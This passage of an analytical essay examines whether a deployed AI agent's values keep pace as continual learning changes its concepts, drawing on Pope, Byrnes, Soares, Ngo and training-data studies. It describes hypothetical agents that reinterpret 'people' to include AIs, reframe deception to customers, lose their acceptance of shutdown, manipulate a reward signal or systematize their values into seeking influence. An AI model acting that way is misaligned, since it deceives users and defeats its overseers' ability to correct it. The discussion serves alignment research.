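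An earlier result comes somewhat closer to a change of concepts. The planar unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured a limit, and OpenAI's model showed that the number can be higher. Physics World reports the company's claim that the model did this by applying ideas from algebraic number theory to an elementary geometry question. The model found a more useful way to represent the same points. This resembles the milder case on the Arbital page, in which an agent finds a more efficient representation of the same diamonds. But both representations of the points came from existing mathematics.

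The Riemann proof is harder to judge because it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge himself considered it unreadable. The proof could contain an important new concept. Alpöge's account, as described in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), suggests a mixture of old and new. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

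Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows more clearly what agents learn during a run. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, and the task was to write the proof in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to complete the first version and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way. The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Fan and colleagues applied much the same remedy to memory.

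Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, then achieved the same result without that platform or a researcher steering the work. They gave 1,000 agents 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The agents had no internet access. They used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. They submitted proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them. The agents finished in 28.7 hours.

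The agents already knew mathematics, Lean and how to use a database from their weights, and Anthropic's staff gave them the main definitions and a hint of the route. During the run they learned how to divide up the work, what the other agents had finished, which lemmas held, and more formal details than any single agent could have kept in its context window.

This run had all three of Byrnes's ingredients. The agents generated proofs, Lean selected the valid ones, and the team built on them, using notes and files where Byrnes might have expected weight updates. It shows that agents can accumulate a great deal through text when a program can check each step. The agents probably coined some auxiliary definitions, as anyone writing a long formal proof does. But they were formalizing a theory that people had finished three decades earlier, so the run is weak evidence that agents can acquire a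 new field.

To separate what a system learned from what it already had, someone would have to keep a field out of its training data, as in Byrnes's linear algebra test. The mathematical systems of 2026, by contrast, had the advantage of starting with most of published mathematics in their weights, and they worked in the subject where mistakes are easiest to catch. If an agent that handles insurance claims forms a new concept of a "suspicious" customer, no program can check whether the concept is a good one.

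### Changing what an old concept covers

An agent can change a concept that matters to its values without learning a new field of mathematics. Herd's agent, which decides that "people" includes some animals or some AIs, could save its conclusion in one sentence. The model would already know every word in that sentence, so Byrnes's argument about stacks of new concepts would not apply.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives a human example. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that being the same person over time consists only of psychological continuity. He inferred that no sharp boundary separates one's future self from other people, and that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to everyone else's. If an agent that manages somebody's retirement savings reached the same conclusion, it might see less reason to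 put its client's old age ahead of a stranger's.

An agent with a memory can carry such a conclusion into later sessions. These examples show that such a change is possible, but they don't show that it is common. The memory tests suggest that an agent might well apply its new concept in one session and forget it in the next. The model had also encountered Parfit's arguments, and the usual objections to them, in training before it received most of its value training.

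## Are values and world model updated together in training, and does deployment end that?

A language model's values and world model mostly don't change together during training, so the first half of premise 3 is largely false. A model forms most of its concepts before anyone deliberately trains its values, and value feedback then acts on a nearly finished world model. Before release, the developer decides which training comes last and tests the result, but continual learning after release can take away both of these advantages.

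### What "together" could mean

People can update their values and their world model together. Suppose a four-year-old has learned that sharing is good, and gives half of her brother's sandwich to a friend. Her father explains that it wasn't hers to share. From that one correction, she learns something about property and about how to behave, at the same time and in the same brain.

Premise 3 could mean that a language model's values and world model are in the same weights, that they change at the same time, or that the same feedback corrects both.

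A newly released model has no separate component for values. The same weights produce both its account of how refunds work and its reluctance to lie about them. But sharing weights doesn't keep values and beliefs consistent, any more than storing two documents on one disk does. Text memory also reduces the sharing, because after a few months at work some of an agent's beliefs are in files, while its values are still mostly in the weights.

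Whether the same feedback corrects both depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, the only feedback is prediction error. Training tries to lower a number called the loss, which for each token is:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A model can lower this loss by predicting a cruel remark as well as by predicting a kind one.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give its loss, which has the same form:

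loss = −average of log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to instruction x. The difference is in the data. If a tenant asks whether to tell the landlord about a leak, a good answer is honest and includes facts about leases, and the model can lower its loss by learning either the honesty or the facts.

In one common form of training on human preferences, a second model gives each answer a single score, r(x, y). Training then maximises:

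average r(x, y) − β × (distance from the earlier model)

The distance measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving. An answer can score low because people would find it false or because they would find it unkind, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Post-training feedback therefore acts on beliefs and values at once, but by then the model has formed most of its concepts.

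### How late value training comes

Developers rarely publish their whole training schedule, but the Allen Institute for AI has published one for its open models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model trained first on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve its mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 100 billion to prepare it for long documents. These three stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

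The difference in computing is larger still. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted about 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single specialised chip) for the base model, and 7,128 for the post-training of the ordinary chat version:

7,128 ÷ (1,120,912 + 7,128) ≈ 0.6%

Post-training the version that reasons at length before answering took 96,561 GPU-hours, about 8% of the total. Both figures exclude an early round of fine-tuning that Morrison and colleagues count as part of the base.

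Only some of this post-training concerns values. Most of the extra work on the reasoning version went into reinforcement learning, largely on tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. About 150,000 of its 2.15 million conversations, or 7%, were safety examples. A company that trains its models on a constitution may well do more training on values. But adding more mathematics and code to post-training doesn't give the model more feedback on its values.

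A model's values can change very early in post-training. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. For one small model trained on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of fine-tuning. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on a different dataset.

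Preference training after fine-tuning usually had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which those values differed, preference training did change the models' stances. Political stances are a narrow measure of values, but a model can't learn what immigration is in the first tenth of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must have changed what the model said about a concept it already had.

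Value training could start earlier. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave some of them millions of synthetic documents about AIs that behave well under pressure, about 1% of the training data. They then posed dilemmas with two answers, such as whether an AI should make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The base model trained without these documents chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. A difference remained after identical post-training. When the prompt also asked for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

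Ordinary text has an effect too. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the training data, the base model's rate fell from 45% to 31%. So models acquire some dispositions while forming their concepts, which means values and world model partly develop at the same time. But the model acquires these dispositions by predicting text, and nobody corrects its values each time a concept changes. The models were also small, and the test had them choose between two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

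### The last word

Most of a model's concepts never received value feedback during training, so deployment doesn't remove any. The model also gets very little practice at carrying its values over to new concepts, because its concepts change most before most of its value training, whereas the child with the sandwich gets years of such practice. If a deployed agent's values do keep up with its changing world model, it probably won't be because developers trained them to.

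Value training benefits from coming late, because no later stage overwrites it. Tice and colleagues found that timing matters. They added their documents only in the last 1% of base training, using about a tenth as many as when they spread them throughout. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% they got by spreading the full set throughout.

The last stage of training doesn't always determine how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues cite work in which models tended to revert to behavior learned in pre-training. Value training also isn't always the last stage, since Olmo 3's final stage was reinforcement learning on mostly checkable tasks. But a developer who dislikes the result can train the model again before anyone uses it.

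When agents kept no memory between sessions, each session began with the developer's final version of the agent. An agent could reason its way to a strange view of what counts as harm during one session, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that such reasoning had no effect on later sessions.

If the agent can save its conclusion, later sessions begin with a note that it wrote after its value training ended. The weights still contain the results of that training, and the agent may reject the note. A weight update, however, can change those results directly.

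Either kind of update could also change which cases a trained disposition covers, as with Herd's agent and "people". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that a refusal that works reliably in a frozen model may fail once the model has learned to frame the same request differently. For example, an agent that refuses to deceive customers might, after months in sales, come to regard some deceptions as "managing expectations" and stop refusing them. Tests before release would also reveal less about such an agent.

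### Pope's argument from evolution

A few notes could outweigh months of training, though this may seem unlikely. Humans are the usual example of fast learning overriding the slow process that produced the learner. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people then learned enough to invent contraception. Some writers on AI expect a similar "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its alignment does not.

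Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human case happened for reasons that don't apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies. Natural selection then changes the species' genes slightly, and the next generation starts learning again from the beginning. Humans avoid some of this loss because culture passes part of what each generation learns on to the next.

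Pope supports this with some rough arithmetic. Suppose a brain makes two learning updates a second, and a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Evolution makes one update in that time. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture, that still leaves:

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 100,000

By this estimate, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The estimate counts a brain update as equal to an evolutionary one, although Pope suspects that brain updates are better. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, culture would still advance about 1,000 times faster.

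On this account, human progress accelerated because culture allowed what people learned to accumulate, while brains improved only gradually. Pope argues that AI developers don't waste learning on a comparable scale, because they put most of their effort into one large model and keep its weights rather than training millions of short-lived learners and deleting them.

Pope also thinks that contraception is a poor example of trained values failing in new surroundings. Modern people learn from scratch in the modern world, with their brains' reward signals correcting them throughout. In machine-learning terms, a modern person and her Stone Age ancestor are two training runs on different data, not one model trained in the Stone Age and then deployed in a city. A released model that starts work in an unfamiliar company is closer to being trained in one setting and deployed in another, but if Pope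 is right, contraception is no evidence about what will happen to that model's values.

To repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, according to Pope, a developer would have to do all of the following:

1. Deliberately create an inner learner whose own objective does not mention human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process that created it.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from that outer process.

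In the human case, the inner learner is the brain. It learns to predict its sensory input and satisfy its reward circuits, and neither objective includes leaving descendants. Evolution doesn't correct a person who learns the wrong thing. Pope thinks a developer who copied this arrangement would be making an obviously dangerous design choice.

### How deployed agents compare

Pope was writing about training, which preserves what a model learns, whereas conversations in 2023 did not. Jan Kulveit's reply to Pope, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to see whether it still knows. The model learned quickly within a conversation but lost everything it had learned when the conversation ended, much as animals in Pope's account lose what they learn when they die. Memory files carry learning from one session to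 the next, roughly as culture carried it between generations, so deployed agents are a fair test of Pope's conditions.

**An objective without human values.** Agents partly meet this condition, because the feedback they get at work is mostly about whether they did the job. But when an agent writes notes, the model that chooses what to save has already had value training, so an honest agent may well save honest lessons. This makes it unlike a newborn brain, which evolution never gave a general aim of leaving descendants.

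Test-time training is closer to the human case. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a Google research design in which part of the network trains itself to recall which pieces of information belong together, an objective that doesn't involve values.

Pope suggests looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer process does. Current agents don't come close to this. Text memory doesn't update any parameters. Cursor's Composer does update its weights, but it has no separate inner learner, only one model that keeps training on a new reward.

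Amounts of text give a looser comparison. HunterJay's made-up agent does ten tasks a day at half a million tokens each, or five million tokens a day. At that rate it would take about 3,000 years to process as much text as Olmo 3 did in pre-training:

5.5 trillion ÷ 5 million = 1.1 million days

A million such agents would do it in just over a day. Each agent saves 1,000 tokens of notes per task, or one in 500 of the tokens it processed, which is a larger share than the one in 10,000 that Pope assumes for culture. But together the agents would write 10 billion tokens of notes a day, and a million-token context window holds one ten-thousandth of that. Reading text also changes a model much less than training on it does.

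A future version of Titans could reach Pope's figure. If it updated its memory with every token, an agent reading five million tokens a day would make a billion updates in 200 days. This estimate is generous, since Titans groups tokens before updating, and a new model release involves far more than one outer update. The updates would also have to persist between sessions. The largest Titans model in the published experiments had only 760 million parameters.

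Pope doubts that developers would ever find such a large imbalance efficient. He cites a method for teaching models to learn quickly, which used 10 to 40 times more computing in its inner loop than in its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner loop. Pope also doubted that all of OpenAI's work on tuning GPT-4 used as much computing as the final training run, but Olmo 3 doesn't fit that guess. Morrison and colleagues found that Olmo 3's experiments and failed runs used 6.85 million GPU-hours, against 1.49 million for the final runs. That is 4.6 times as much, still far less than a billion times.

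Agents don't currently meet the condition that no one supervises them. Cursor's tests and Claude Code's readable notes let people intervene, whereas evolution could not intervene. But supervision is sometimes limited, because agents can save notes without anyone's approval and people may not notice a change in an agent's values.

### Pope's exception

Pope accepts that AI could advance very quickly in other ways, such as by AIs contributing to AI research or by AIs seeking out and refining their own training data. He considers the second riskier because it could create strange feedback loops that lead an AI away from values people can live with. A model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture, so letting it change the data is more dangerous than letting it find a better training algorithm.

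He still thinks the risk is manageable. Training a model to act a certain way in certain circumstances mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. He worries more about longer-term effects, especially when developers train later models on the outputs of earlier ones.

This exception describes some deployed agents fairly well. Absolute Zero invents the tasks it then trains on. Composer trains on what users did in response to its work, so each version affects the data for the next. Agents that condense old sessions into notes also refine their own data, although the notes don't change the weights. Pope expected self-improvement to slow down when an AI ran out of new information about a field, but deployed agents keep getting new information. Continual learning may therefore not meet his criteria for repeating human evolution but still be an example of the process he considers riskier.

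### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that Pope's conditions are too strict. He argued that it shouldn't matter whether a developer creates an inner learner deliberately, and that the learner needn't be billions of times more powerful, as long as it is better at the relevant kind of learning. He also argued that supervision helps only if it works. For example, natural selection has always constrained culture, since a community that has no children must recruit its members from elsewhere, but this constraint hasn't kept culture aimed at leaving descendants, and it has become even less effective as culture has sped up.

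Pope answered that the list covers only a leap with the same causes as the human one, and that an AI's values could go wrong in many other ways. This seems right, but it limits what the test can show, because an agent that meets none of the conditions could still learn, once deployed, to apply its values badly.

The two also disagree about evidence. Mowshowitz argued that if humans had advanced slowly while consciously trying to leave descendants, people would have taken it as good news about AI. The actual history must then be at least slightly bad news. Pope replied that the loss and recovery of lifetime learning would have produced a leap anyway:

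P(human leap | learners in general tend to leap) ≈ P(human leap | they don't) ≈ 1

If both probabilities are about 1, the leap is no evidence for either view. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on Pope being right about what caused the leap.

Kulveit argues that nobody understands the cause well enough to say. Animals already had ways to pass on what they learned, including teaching and imitation. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex respond similarly when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make one, which suggests considerable capacity for imitation. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable, and brains already had the means, it's odd that the advantage went unused for so long.

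Kulveit offers an alternative account in which culture was a second evolutionary process, with ideas spreading between brains and the successful ones surviving. This process could have started with a short string of information rather than a wider channel. He imagines a world where anyone who can repeat the right 128 bits can cast a useful spell. For AI agents, whether ideas start to spread and compete in a memory would then matter more than the memory's size.

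A commenter defends a view closer to Pope's, pointing out that Neanderthal stone tools barely changed in half a million years, while our own species' technology kept accelerating. But I doubt anyone could be confident of the cause.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI development, and offers a different comparison in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He imagines a designer, Ev, who builds the first humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave descendants. She gives them a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain, tests them in the Africa of the time, and is satisfied. She then leaves them alone until 2025, when she returns to find ice cream, video games and birth control. People still have the drives she gave them, but they have created choices she never considered.

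Ev's story requires only a designer who finishes her work and leaves while her creations keep learning. It doesn't depend on a billion-fold imbalance or on learning that vanishes at death. AI developers don't have to leave for 100,000 years as Ev does, and Byrnes accepts that supervision during deployment would make a large difference.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* calls this gap "slack", meaning the room a learner has before an outer process corrects it. A commenter adds that frequent chances to correct an AI are useful only if people can and will take them. Among current products, the gap is a few hours for Composer, while a note in Claude Code's memory can affect session after session for months before anyone opens the file.

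## Would values follow a changed world model without feedback?

Nobody knows whether an agent's values would follow a large change in its world model. Current models probably cope with small changes, because they have a fairly good idea of what people want and can work out what an old instruction means in a new setting. Premise 4 is most plausible when an agent has to decide what one of its own values means. If it decides badly, no test fails and no prediction turns out wrong, so the agent may have no reason to reconsider.

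### When "people" comes to include AIs

Suppose Herd's agent, which concludes that "people" includes some AIs, works on a company's help desk. Its developers trained it to be helpful to people, and it still is. Last week it would have shut down a stuck copy of another agent to free up a computer for a customer, but now it hesitates because it counts the copy among the people it should help.

Herd says that a conclusion like this "effectively" changes what an agent considers important, and compares the agent to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. But a child like that usually cared about animals already, and the new fact lets her apply that value correctly. A commenter on Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* gives a plainer example of new information changing what someone does without changing their values. Someone about to wire money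 to a friend notices that the account number belongs to a stranger and uses the right number instead.

The help-desk agent hasn't discovered anything comparable. It already knew about AIs and has only changed what it means by "people". Since the agent now prefers different outcomes, this looks like a change of values. It could also be an error, if the developers meant humans and the agent misunderstood them. Or the agent could be right, if people are worth helping because of something that some AIs turn out to share. In that case, the agent has understood the value better than its developers did.

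One way to tell these apart is to ask what would change the agent's mind. If it counted the copy as a person because the copy wrote that it was frightened, evidence about how models come to write such sentences might change its mind. In that case, the mistake was in its world model. If it would change its mind once the developers explained whom they meant, it had misread its instructions. If neither would change its mind, its values have changed in the sense that matters to anyone relying on it.

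Sometimes there may be no right answer. Byrnes makes this point with Ev, the imaginary designer who wanted her humans to leave descendants. Suppose humans one day replace their DNA with an artificial molecule that doesn't get cancer. Ev might be pleased or horrified, and either reaction would be compatible with everything she did when she designed humans. The diamond maximizer's programmers were in the same position with carbon-14. After release, the agent will often have to settle such questions itself, in the middle of a task.

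Developers can't easily stop an agent from drawing conclusions like this. Herd points out that people mostly bother to remember conclusions that would change how they act. An agent that saves what seems important would therefore save this one. Herd sees no neat way to separate such learning from the kind that makes the agent useful.

### Translating a utility function

An agent can extend a concept like "people" to fit a new world model, but not a concept that has disappeared from the model. *Ontological Crisis*, by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, compares this to a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild preferences that no longer make sense. They think an AI in this position might keep pursuing its old goals, which could be disastrous, or rebuild them into unfriendly ones. It might also lose its ability to understand the world at all, in which case it would pose no threat.

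De Blanc worked out a way to do the rebuilding mathematically. The agent's utility function, U, can score only the states of its old model, so de Blanc constructs a map, φ, from the new states to the old ones. To score a new state, the agent finds the old state it corresponds to and uses that state's score:

new utility(s) = U(φ(s))

A new state may have no exact counterpart, so φ gives a probability for each old state, and the new score is an average:

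new utility(s) = Σ (probability that s corresponds to old state t) × U(t)

In De Blanc's example, a robot believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

To find φ, de Blanc's program looks for the translation that makes the two models behave as much alike as possible. It also needs a second map from old states back to new ones. If the program translates a square in the five-square model into the four-square model, predicts there what happens when the robot steps right, and translates the result back, the answer should match the five-square model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should give the same predictions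 of what the robot sees. The program adds up the mismatches using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It then gradually adjusts both maps to reduce the total.

The best result from ten runs was this:

| New square | Corresponding old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
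| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The robot still walks to the right end, as most people would expect. The map also works for a goal that comes in degrees. If the robot had scored the old squares 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle square would get:

0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 2 ≈ 1.5

The five new scores would be 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, so the robot would still prefer every step to the right.

Here an agent's values follow its world model without anyone stepping in. But de Blanc's method needs the old and new models in full, as lists of states with the probability of every move between states, and the robot's senses and actions have to stay the same. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. No developer appears to have built a step like this into a deployed agent.

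It is hard to see how anyone could do so for a language model, which has neither a list of states nor a utility function. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that human values aren't separable objects either, and that a single value isn't one part of the brain, one concept or one plan. For example, someone who meets an old friend may feel a warmth that soon fades, because the habits that made up the friendship are gone and the feeling alone doesn't bring them back. If a model's values are spread out in a similar way, there is no separate object to put into the formula.

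Even a workable version could give answers that nobody chose. De Blanc's program matches states by what they predict, which may have little to do with why anyone valued them. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, so the program might well count diamonds made of either. Similarly, an AI that answers messages much as a human colleague does might be matched partly to "person".

De Blanc also considers avoiding the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensory input, such as a reward signal, because the agent's senses stay the same when its beliefs about physics change. He finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may try to manipulate the signal.

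A deployed model reinterprets its instructions much less formally. If it had been told to keep a server running and the company then moved to a cloud platform, it would work out that whoever wrote the instruction wanted the service to stay available. This works if the model understands what people want and is inclined to act on it.

### Why the world corrects beliefs more than values

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the best-known argument for premise 4 in *AGI Ruin*. He writes that when a belief is wrong, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". An agent that reasons badly also makes bad predictions, so training tends to correct its reasoning too. Goals are different, because an agent could consistently pursue any of a huge number of them. If two goals lead to the same behavior in every case that training covers, no feedback from the world corrects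 the wrong one.

The false note about Redis shows what he means, because Claude corrects it when a test fails. The help-desk agent that has started to count AIs as people gets no such signal, because it can still predict tomorrow's support requests exactly as well as before.

The contrast is somewhat less sharp in practice. Agents in Ren and Zhang's benchmark kept using outdated records after the world had changed, so experience doesn't always correct false beliefs either. People also object to bad behavior. For example, a customer who has to wait because the agent is looking after another AI will probably complain. But such a complaint is value feedback, and premise 4 is about what happens without it.

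Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), adds a reason to expect skills to spread further than good values. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons rest on a simple common structure, as sums about bags of apples all rest on arithmetic. An AI that learns enough of them gets pulled towards general competence. In Soares's account, that competence is compatible with many different goals, and no similar force pulls the AI towards the goals its developers wanted.

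Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to pursue objectives written in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. It also gives good answers to moral dilemmas. Then its abilities suddenly extend to many new fields. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. The AI keeps that lesson because accurate beliefs help with almost everything, but it loses its training to accept being switched off because being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal.

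Soares claims here that nothing pulls an AI's goals towards good ones, and that growing competence wears away some good behavior. The second claim is harder to accept for an agent like the one on the help desk. An agent that closes a support ticket and stops has little to lose from being switched off. The claim is more plausible for an agent that spends months on one large project.

Byrnes's story about Ev supports the first claim. When Ev tested her humans, they left about as many descendants as they could, although none of them explicitly aimed to. Her test couldn't reveal the missing aim because drives such as hunger and lust were enough to produce that result in the Africa of the time. The missing aim mattered a great deal once people could remake their surroundings. Today people don't bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, and some take Ozempic because they dislike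 the appetite Ev gave them.

Byrnes also reports a reply from Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who argue that Ev ought to be fairly happy because humans haven't died out, most people still want children, and their descendants may one day settle the universe. Byrnes thinks that depends on what she originally wanted, which the story leaves open, but he insists that she would be surprised. A developer whose agent had passed every test might be similarly surprised, though not necessarily unpleasantly.

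### Whether values are easier to learn than skills

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that it is much easier to judge whether a situation is good than to bring it about. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and small children know very well what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Language models are also trained on an enormous amount of text about human values, because people love to discuss them, so a model learns those values with almost no extra training while it learns about everything else.

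Preferences can therefore concern things far beyond anyone's abilities. Byrnes, summarising this view, gives the example that he firmly opposes making a super-plague, though he has no idea how to make one. An AI that picked up this preference from people would have it before it had the skill to make one. Pope takes a similar view. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working through sudden gains in capability.

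Millidge's most concrete evidence is that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, are often tiny. A developer can add a small network, or even a single layer, to a large language model to turn its internal features into a score. This suggests that values are simple, but only once the large model has supplied the right concepts. If later training rearranges the features, the small network's inputs may no longer represent what they used to.

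He also points out that an AI can be cautious about values. If it isn't sure whether something is good, it can assume it's bad and will usually do fine, whereas learning a skill requires it to explore. This is sensible advice for an agent that knows it is unsure, but the help-desk agent isn't unsure, because it has already reached a conclusion and saved it.

A bigger problem is that Millidge mostly shows that an AI will understand human values, rather than adopt them. Soares accepts that models may answer moral questions as well as any others, but doesn't find this reassuring. Chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but nobody would conclude that a cleverer chimp is more likely to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of reproduction. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* likewise argues that the main obstacle isn't AIs misunderstanding what their supervisors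 want. Millidge concedes part of this, saying that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent, and that an agent trained hard against a weaker reward model may find and exploit the reward model's blind spots.

Millidge is probably right about the understanding. It would be odd if a model learned new physics and forgot what people mean by "diamond". A commenter on Byrnes's post adds that developers give AIs a far richer account of human values than Ev gave her humans, since training data includes case law, philosophy and millions of personal anecdotes. This weakens premise 4 considerably for an agent that already wants to do what people meant, but much less for one whose good behavior is a set of habits that happened to pass the tests.

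Experiments don't settle which of these describes current models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests training a model on documents meant to shape its alignment. The documents affected results on tests close to the training data, but the effect shrank on tests further from it. On realistic chat and agent tasks, a model trained on documents about aligned behavior scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned behavior. OpenAI calls these early negative results and still hopes that other versions will work better. The results count against this way of instilling values, and they make the success of Tice and colleagues, who tested their models with two-choice dilemmas, look less impressive. But OpenAI doesn't compare how far values spread with how far skills spread from the same amount of training.

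### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes accepts much of Millidge's argument. He agrees that a robust motive to be helpful can guide an AI in many kinds of situations that nobody foresaw. But he doubts that the motive would stay robust in an AI that kept generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them, because such an AI would repeatedly change its own concepts and options.

People might stay involved in every discovery and explain what they want in light of it. Most people used AI this way when Byrnes was writing in January 2025, and he was happy with that. But he expected developers to build systems that could make progress without human involvement, and nobody could delegate a chief executive's job to an AI that stopped for instructions at each new idea.

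An AI might also apply its ingenuity only to its task, finding new ways to fold proteins, say, without reexamining its wish to be helpful. Byrnes reports that Soares argued against this in a discussion with the writer Holden Karnofsky. Soares thinks open-ended learning requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes isn't sure he agrees, and calls this step neither fine by default nor doomed.

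Developers could try to do better than Ev by explicitly giving an AI the right goal. Byrnes says only that such plans aren't certain to cause human extinction. The goal would have to survive repeated ontological crises, and there is no precedent for making a learned concept a permanent goal.

Byrnes also raises a problem that Millidge's argument doesn't address. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses because people in authority want it, though he thinks its risks far outweigh its benefits. An AI that faithfully learned human preferences would go along with them. Developers who want an AI that can tell people they are mistaken need to base its values on something other than people's current preferences.

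Developers could take an easier way out, which Byrnes calls a cop-out, by giving AIs humanlike social and moral drives and accepting whatever the AIs came to want. Parents similarly don't know what the next generation will value, but they are generally content to leave the future to it. Byrnes doesn't think that present training would produce AIs with these drives by default.

Byrnes argued that the behavior of existing models couldn't settle the question because they didn't yet learn in this open-ended way. Anthropic's agents have since built extensively on their own results while formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, but proving lemmas in Lean gives an agent very little reason to reconsider whom it should help.

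### How reflection can replace old values

In the cases discussed so far, an agent's values either fail to keep up with its world model or have to survive a change in it. An agent could also revise its values by thinking about them. Ngo calls it value systematization when an agent learns to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader value.

Utilitarians are his clearest human example. They begin with much the same moral feelings as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only because it usually makes people better off, and then start lying when honesty wouldn't do that.

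Ngo compares this to science, where general relativity turned Newton's mechanics into a special case. But a scientific theory has to match the data, whereas the only check on a new value is how well it preserves the old ones. Ngo calls this conservatism, and an agent has to trade it off against simplicity. People weigh the two very differently, and most feel no urge to systematize their taste in food.

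A change in the world model can shift that balance. Ngo notes that a value is simple or complicated only in relation to the concepts an agent already has. "Doing what God wants" is a simple goal for a believer but a bizarre one for an atheist. After an agent's concepts change, a value that used to be awkward to express may become the obvious summary of several others.

When Derek Parfit changed his mind about personal identity, his values changed too. Once he no longer saw a sharp boundary between himself and everyone else, he had no reason to treat concern for his own future and concern for other people as two different things. He inferred the new value from his new concept of personal identity, without needing any feedback on his values.

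One of Ngo's examples for AI is very close to Herd's. An AI that values both human morality and coordinating with other AIs might merge the two into "benevolence towards other agents". Ngo finds some other possibilities more worrying. For example, an AI that values both emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might systematize the two into gaining influence over people.

A commenter doubts that an agent would ever make such a switch. If it cares about three things, and a fourth sums them up, it still cares about the three. It might use the fourth as a shortcut, but it would keep checking the shortcut against the original three. The commenter imagines someone who wants a certain gear to turn once a minute, and who would still want that after learning what the rest of the machine does.

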